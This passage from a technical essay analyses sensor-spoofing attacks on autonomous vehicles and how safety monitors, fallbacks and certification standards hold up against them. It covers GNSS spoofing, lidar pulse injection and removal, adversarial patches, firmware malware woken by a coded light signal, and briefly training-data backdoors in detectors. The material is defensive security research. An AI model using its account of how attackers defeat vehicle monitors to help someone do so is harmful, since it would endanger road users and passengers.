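| Starts it when any possible state is in the trigger set | 0.580 | step 13 | yes |
| Does the same with out-of-date states | 18.5 | step 18 | no |

The monitor in the fourth row is set-valued, meaning it acts on every state that fits the readings. It stayed safe and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that reacted to any disagreement. The best-fit monitor also stayed safe, but only because this attack didn't distort its estimate enough to make it unsafe, and it has no guarantee against other attacks.

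The last row shows a mistake that would be easy to make in practice. The monitor uses a short history of readings to work out the possible states at the start of that history. It then has to calculate how each one has changed since. Without this calculation, the monitor reacted two steps after the network had become unsafe.

Set-valued monitoring generalises the rules for channels that measure the same distance. If two readings conflict and at most one channel is false, either reading could be true, so the monitor uses the shorter one. With three channels and the same limit, a reading that disagrees with both others could be true only if those two were false, so the monitor discards it.

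The method keeps the system safe because the true state is always one of the possible states, and the monitor reacts to the most dangerous of them. This holds even when the system isn't 2*q*-sparse observable. But an attacker who controls more than *q* channels could exclude the true state from the set, so the designer has to set *q* high enough. The fallback also has to work from the true state and start early enough to cover any delay.

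An attacker can still force the fallback by making the readings consistent with a dangerous state. No monitor that reads only these channels can prevent this without risking a missed trigger. Meeting the 2*q* condition therefore improves availability (the share of time the main controller can do its job), while the set-valued monitor provides safety.

Noise reduces availability further by making more states fit. Al-Eryani shows that the safety outputs of two possible states can differ by at most

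*D* = 2*v̄*/*γ*,

where *v̄* is an upper limit on the total noise over the observation. The number *γ* measures how clearly a change in the safety output shows up in the readings after removing the worst 2*q* channels. The designer has to leave a gap of at least *D* between the states in which the main controller should run undisturbed and the trigger set. In one configuration with a gap of 0.1, a noise limit of 0.03 gave a spread of 0.066, which was acceptable, but a limit of 0.1 gave 0.22, which was not. For a car, *D* would add to the margin in the braking rule, with the same cost in unnecessary stops.

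Checking the value of *γ* also guards against errors in calculating *q*. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data with an error of only 0.14%, the network seemed to tolerate three false channels instead of one. The fitting errors replaced exact zeros with tiny coefficients, so the software treated hidden directions as visible. The same could happen with a car if a fitted model gave its wheel sensor a slight dependence on position. A designer should therefore require *γ* to exceed a stated minimum, not just zero.

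A vehicle might be able to reduce the number of possible states by moving. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) add small changes to a simulated drone's commands, chosen to make the readings of secure and falsified sensors diverge. They validated the method against stealthy attacks on GNSS and lidar together. It needs some secure sensors, and it would not expose Al-Eryani's attack, because the difference between the two explanations in that attack doesn't depend on the commands.

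### Tests on vehicles

The figures for the mobile network don't carry over to cars or drones, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms do. In that network, small deviations grow by nearly half at each step, whereas a vehicle's position error does not grow by itself. The proof that two explanations can fit the same readings does carry over, as does the policy of acting on every explanation that fits.

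Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested a related policy on a real quadcopter. Their software works out every plausible state, finds the commands that are safe in all of them, and picks the one closest to the main controller's. If no such command exists, it commands the drone to stop moving. The drone had to stay inside a 6-by-6-metre square while the team falsified one of its two position readings along one axis. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when the false reading was constant, scaled down or shifted by 1.5 metres. With the new filter, it returned to the square and continued its route in all three cases, though it kept farther from one edge when the reading was shifted.

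This is good evidence that the algorithm runs on a real drone, but not that the drone had independent sensors. Both readings were copies of the same navigation output, and the team altered one in software. The guarantee covers one false measurement out of eight, but a GNSS spoofer could falsify four, namely a navigation unit's position and speed along both axes.

The fallback also needs care, because it can depend on a spoofed sensor. To stop in mid-air, a drone needs to measure its own speed, and the helicopter at White Sands was hovering when false GPS signals drove it down. Full braking in a car is more robust because it doesn't depend on the car's position.

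Nonlinear vehicles need a more complicated theory. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, simulated a steered vehicle with five sensors, two of them false. Any three sensors were enough to determine its state, except when it stood still or drove exactly along one of the axes. The filter kept the vehicle inside its permitted band even though the main controller used only the two false sensors. But with this much redundancy, safety is guaranteed only if the filter can always find a command that suits every plausible state, which is hard to prove in advance. With an exact model, safety would also be guaranteed if the state could be recovered after removing any four sensors.

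The theory fits obstacle detection less well than positioning, because its models describe a fixed list of quantities, such as position and speed, whereas pedestrians appear and disappear. For obstacles, the simpler rule of counting how many channels report something in the path is probably a better guide.

### Counting channels

These results are useful only if the designer counts channels, not sensors or measurements. Suppose a delivery robot has seven estimates of its position:

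| Position estimate | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|
| GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, through one antenna | the GNSS antenna |
| inertial navigation that GNSS keeps correcting | the GNSS antenna |
| lidar scans matched to a stored map | the lidar |
| a camera reading surveyed markers | the camera or the markers |

A majority vote among seven independent estimates would tolerate three false ones, but a spoofer who imitates all four GNSS constellations controls five of the seven and outvotes the lidar and camera. The robot is safer if it treats GNSS as one of three channels, so that the lidar and camera outvote a spoofed GNSS estimate two to one. This still assumes that the lidar map and the marker survey don't share an error.

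The channel count also depends on the attack, so a designer needs a separate count for each kind. Two inertial sensors of the same model may count as one channel against an attack with sound. Sensors of different types usually have different resonant frequencies, according to *SoK*, so they are harder to disturb together.

Agreement between several programs gives no extra protection if they read the same false channels. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. The monitor could not detect false data that misled all five consistently. Each agent accurately reported what it inferred from its data, and no trust score fell below 0.48 while the network went far beyond its safe limit. The monitor could detect a faulty agent, and cut the score of one with a wrong report from 1.00 to 0.02.

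No theorem determines how many channels an attacker will control. *SoK* points out that cross-checking relies on some sensors remaining uncompromised, and it describes simultaneous attacks on several sensors as difficult. Setting *q* to 1 therefore seems reasonable for a car passing a roadside attacker. It is harder to justify for a drone that lands at the same place every day, because an attacker there has time to prepare both a GNSS transmitter and a false marker.

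### When every channel is honest

An attacker can also create a real danger that the sensors report accurately. In the mobile network, phones could overload a cell with genuine traffic. On a road, someone could push a shopping trolley in front of a car. Authentication and voting can't detect these attacks because no channel is false.

The monitor receives correct data here, so it starts the fallback in time if the danger develops slowly enough. Safety then depends on whether the fallback can handle the danger. When Al-Eryani simulated extra traffic in one cell, the system stayed safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period but failed at 5 because the load was too much for the fallback.

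A car has a similar limit. If the trolley in the braking example appears 10 metres ahead, the car will hit it at 39 km/h even if every sensor reports it correctly and the monitor brakes at once. Only a lower speed or a longer view of the road would have prevented the collision. If the trolley appears 40 metres ahead, the car stops safely, but the attacker has still blocked the road without spoofing anything.

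## Attacking the sensor compared with attacking the learned model

Pushing a trolley into the road takes no technical skill, but most other attacks require equipment and knowledge. How much they require depends on whether the attacker falsifies a sensor's signal or exploits the learned model that interprets it. Comparing these two kinds of attack can test the claim that relying on simple sensors only moves the vulnerability from the model to the sensor.

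### What each attack requires

Attackers exploit learned models mainly with patches and shaped objects. A patch is a printed or projected pattern that makes a neural network misread a scene in camera images, and a shaped object does the same with lidar data. In both cases the sensor works correctly and the error arises in the model. The table compares these attacks with two attacks on signals.

| | Patch or shaped object | Pulses against a lidar | GNSS spoofing |
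|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | a printer or cheap materials | a laser with an aiming system | a radio transmitter |
| Knowledge | often the model's inner workings | the type of lidar | the public signal structure and, for a gradual takeover, the victim's position |
| Line of sight | from the vehicle to the object | from the attacker to the lidar | from the transmitter to the antenna |
| Duration | until someone removes the object | while the laser stays on target | while the transmitter runs, though stored errors can last longer |
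| Vehicles reached | any passing vehicle with a vulnerable model | usually one at a time | every receiver in range |
| Evidence left | the object itself | odd returns, if the vehicle records them | radio signals that others can record |

A patch keeps working after the attacker has left, but it is hard to design. *SoK*, a 2025 review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, notes that a patch stays the same while the camera's view of it changes as the vehicle moves. Many of the attacks in the review also assume full access to the victim's model, and versions without that access are usually weaker.

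An attack on the signal needs no access to the model, but knowledge of the vehicle still helps. In 2024, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues examined 12 attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*. An attacker who knew each vehicle's hardware, software and settings and picked the best attack for it could succeed, on average, against 2.9 times as many vehicles as one who attacked blindly.

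### Component results and whole-vehicle results

An attack that fools one part of a vehicle may not change how the vehicle moves. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car make a neural network predict that the car is about to pull out. Baidu's Apollo software makes no prediction for a stationary car, so according to the review *SoK*, the attack probably would not affect it. The review also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors.

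Attacks on signals can fail in the same way. When Kim and colleagues transmitted false GPS signals to their own vehicle outdoors, its estimated position did not move. Its receiver also used other satellite constellations, and its inertial sensor readings did not match the false speed. The attack worked only after the team fitted a GPS-only receiver and made the software give GPS more weight.

Kim and colleagues initially failed to reproduce 6 of the 12 attacks. They then built a tool that fed attacked sensor readings into simulated vehicles and searched for the conditions under which each attack worked. Each attack needed an average of 4.4 kinds of condition, such as a particular flight mode or software version. Once the team met those conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded.

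The team also checked 30,059 logs from real vehicles, recorded between 2016 and 2023. On average, 57% of the configurations met the conditions for an attack. That average needs careful interpretation because half of the 12 attacks are worst-case versions that nobody had demonstrated, such as disturbing every inertial sensor at once. None of the 101 logs from vehicles running the ArduPilot flight software met the conditions for a crash through the demonstrated form of GPS spoofing, but 58% did for a version that imitates every satellite constellation. Vehicles running PX4, a rival program, met the conditions for most attacks in about 61% of logs.

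The developers of ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi had included no countermeasures. Some told the team that better hardware and filters would stop the attacks, a view that the ArduPilot logs partly support but the PX4 logs do not. Others considered sensors the hardware makers' responsibility.

### Learned lidar detectors under attack

Learned detectors can be more vulnerable to removal than to injection. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on recorded drives from Waymo's dataset. The attacks either added a phantom vehicle of 100 to 1,000 points or deleted most of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. Depending on the detector and the setting, 7–54% of the injection attacks and 50–100% of the removal attacks succeeded.

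The table gives results for four of the detectors. The phantoms had 500 to 1,000 points and a fixed position on the road, and the removal attack covered a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Input | Score without attack | Phantom accepted | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera images | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
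| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors with better scores on ordinary data tended to miss fewer hidden vehicles but detect more phantom ones. When the attack deleted every point in a sector of only 20 degrees, all four detectors missed at least 99% of the vehicles. LoGoNet also uses camera images, but they made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method explains why detectors accept phantom vehicles. To give a detector more examples, developers paste recorded vehicles into other scenes, much as an attacker does. When the team added a memory of earlier scans to one detector, it missed slightly fewer hidden vehicles but accepted about 3 percentage points more phantoms. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

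The removal percentages may overstate the danger, and the injection percentages may understate it, because of how the study scored detections. It counted a detection only if the volume shared by the detected box and the vehicle's box was at least 70% of their combined volume. A badly placed box counted as a miss, though it might still make a car brake. The study was also a simulation that deleted points, whereas high-frequency pulses can leave scattered ones.

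Learned detectors rejected about half or more of the phantoms in the table, but a simple monitor that brakes for any group of points in its lane would brake for every phantom that appeared there. The simple monitor does better when points disappear, because it can treat the missing road surface as unknown and brake, while a detector trained to find vehicles detects none.

### Malware inside the lidar

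In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) falsified lidar data from inside the sensor. They modified the firmware of an Ouster lidar in a closed test environment with the manufacturer's help, and found no weakness in the products Ouster sells. The malware changes the points after the lidar has processed the light, so random timing and pulse fingerprints, which only check the incoming light, can't stop it.

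The malware stays inactive until the lidar receives a coded light signal lasting about 0.4 seconds. The attacker does not have to aim precisely. The signal worked from about 90 metres away, after bouncing off walls and ceilings, and on a car passing at roughly 56 km/h. Once active, the malware can add points, delete them or shut the sensor down.

Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each effect on a military-style autonomous vehicle whose driving software and cameras they had not altered. When the malware shut the lidar down, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When it added phantom people, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its mission. When it deleted the points from a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel. These results show how the whole vehicle responded, but each comes from a single demonstration, so they don't provide a success rate. Ambient light outdoors also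 sometimes set off the trigger by accident.

The main difficulty for an attacker is getting the malware into the sensor. The attacker needs access to a supplier, an update channel or a maintenance tool only once, and the altered firmware could then spread through a whole production run. A digital signature does not help if the malicious code enters before the manufacturer signs the firmware. A designer should therefore treat all lidars with the same firmware as one channel when assessing this attack. A monitor that requires visible road would catch crude deletion of lidar data, but malware that can add fake people could probably also add a fake road surface.

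Hallyburton and Pajic recommend vetting suppliers, auditing firmware and having each sensor prove which code it is running. The last measure, called attestation, is not yet standard for sensors. Learned models are similarly vulnerable, because someone who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a lidar detector.

### Three cases for a monitored vehicle

A monitor helps most when an attack fools only the learned model. If a patch stops a camera's neural network from recognising a parked truck, the truck still reflects lidar pulses. Bansal and colleagues deleted obstacles from the learned system's output to model faults, but their monitor would stop the car in the same way if an attack had caused the miss.

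The same protection might work against some shaped objects. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* describes using two small, cheap objects to hide a vehicle from a system combining lidar, camera and radar, in tests on a real vehicle platform. If the objects only cause errors in the learned software, the vehicle's body still returns echoes, and a geometric detector should find it. A direct test would be valuable because few attacks defeat all three sensors at once.

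Perception Simplex reacts only to obstacles, so a patch that hides a stop sign or shifts the apparent lane lines would not trigger it unless an obstacle was also in the way.

An attack that falsifies a sensor shared by the learned model and the monitor can make both fail together. In the traffic barrel example, the vehicle had no separate Simplex monitor, but one that read the same lidar and treated missing returns as free space would also have missed the barrel. The cameras still had a clear view of the scene, so an independent check based on them could have worked if the designer had let it start the fallback.

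In the remaining case, the attacker falsifies only the monitor's sensor and leaves the main controller unaffected. The clearest example is an airliner whose crew can know the aircraft's true position while the terrain warning system uses a false one.

A fallback can also cause the crash it should prevent. When Kim and colleagues used sound to disturb a drone's inertial sensors, the ArduPilot software treated the false readings as strong physical vibration and started its vibration fail-safe. The drone crashed about 90 seconds into the test. When the team turned that fail-safe off, another one, meant for GPS faults, started instead, and the drone crashed at about 140 seconds. With both off, it crashed at about 150 seconds. The fail-safe designed for disturbed sensors started only after the team also disabled an automatic correction of the drone's heading. The attack also affected the main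 controller, which used the same inertial sensors, but the protective software was a main cause of the crashes.

An attacker who wants to cause a collision must take an extra step if the monitor has its own sensor. If the monitor shares the learned model's lidar, an attacker who can falsify that lidar needs no extra step. Both designs make it easier to force a stop. The claim that simple sensors only move the vulnerability is therefore too strong for collisions but largely right for unnecessary stops.

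### What "certifiable" covers

Engineers call a simple monitor certifiable because they can prove what its code does and estimate how often its hardware will fail. A typical target is at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sets similar targets for random hardware failures. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would have about four failures a year, at unrelated times and places.

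An attacker's successes do not follow such a rate. If 60 of those cars pass a roadside device in one hour and the attack works on half of them, 30 monitors fail in that hour. The attacker can also choose a place where failure does the most harm, such as a pedestrian crossing. The hardware is as reliable as before, but its failure rate does not account for this risk.

Redundancy calculations that assume sensors fail independently don't hold under attack either. If two sensors are each out of action for one hour in 10,000, multiplying the probabilities gives only one hour in 100 million when both are out. But an attacker who can reach both sensors can make them fail together.

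Standards for road vehicles treat faults and attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as fog shortening a lidar's range. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not cover the same loss of range when a jammer causes it.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks, manufacturers judge how feasible an attack is instead of how often it will occur. One of the standard's methods scores the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires, much like the comparison at the start of this section. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks before a new vehicle type can be approved. Its list of threats includes forged GNSS messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Neither document sets a maximum rate of successful spoofing.

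Hallyburton and Pajic criticise ISO/SAE 21434 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, for relying heavily on suppliers to certify themselves. They argue that a lidar gets little independent review once a manufacturer has built it into a vehicle, whereas the steering and brakes are among the most closely protected parts.

Aviation's security process standard, DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, divides attacks differently. It addresses intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, which includes malware and the effects of outside systems on the aircraft but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. Jamming is therefore outside its scope. Spoofing is harder to classify because it reaches the aircraft as a radio signal but works by supplying false data.

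A safety case for a monitor should therefore make two claims. The first can give a rate for random failures. The second should state which attacks the monitor withstands, for example that the car still brakes in time if an attacker falsifies the readings of any one of its three obstacle sensors. Reviewers could then test the second claim by attacking each sensor in turn.

### The best case for simple sensors

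The main benefit of simple sensors is fewer unexplained misses, which helps on every journey, whether or not there is an attack. Vehicles encounter trucks far more often than laser attacks, so reducing ordinary errors may save more lives even if the monitor can still be spoofed.

Engineers can also predict more about how a simple detector will respond to an attack. If a monitor brakes whenever it detects ten points in the car's lane, they can work out which false points would stop the car. The ATLAS detectors had no such rule to work from, and those that scored higher on ordinary data were often the easiest to fool with phantoms.

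Simple software also has an advantage against attacks that slow a system down. *SoK* cites attacks that delay learned perception by more than 8 seconds in some cases. In 8 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second travels 120 metres. A geometric algorithm processes a limited number of points in a known maximum time. The braking rule already includes that time, so an attacker can't cause a late stop by slowing the algorithm down.

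Physics also limits what an attacker can do to the signal. For example, it limits how long a distant jammer can hide an approaching obstacle from radar. Designers can turn such limits into speed restrictions or safety margins. A similar limit is much harder to derive for a patch, because the patch's effect depends on what a network has learned.

Finally, most attacks on lidar and radar signals require a person or device to be near the vehicle during the attack. This limits how many vehicles one attacker can reach and increases the chance of getting caught. These constraints apply less to false markers, which work unattended, and to sensors that already contain malware. They apply least to GNSS, where a single transmitter can affect aircraft hundreds of kilometres away.
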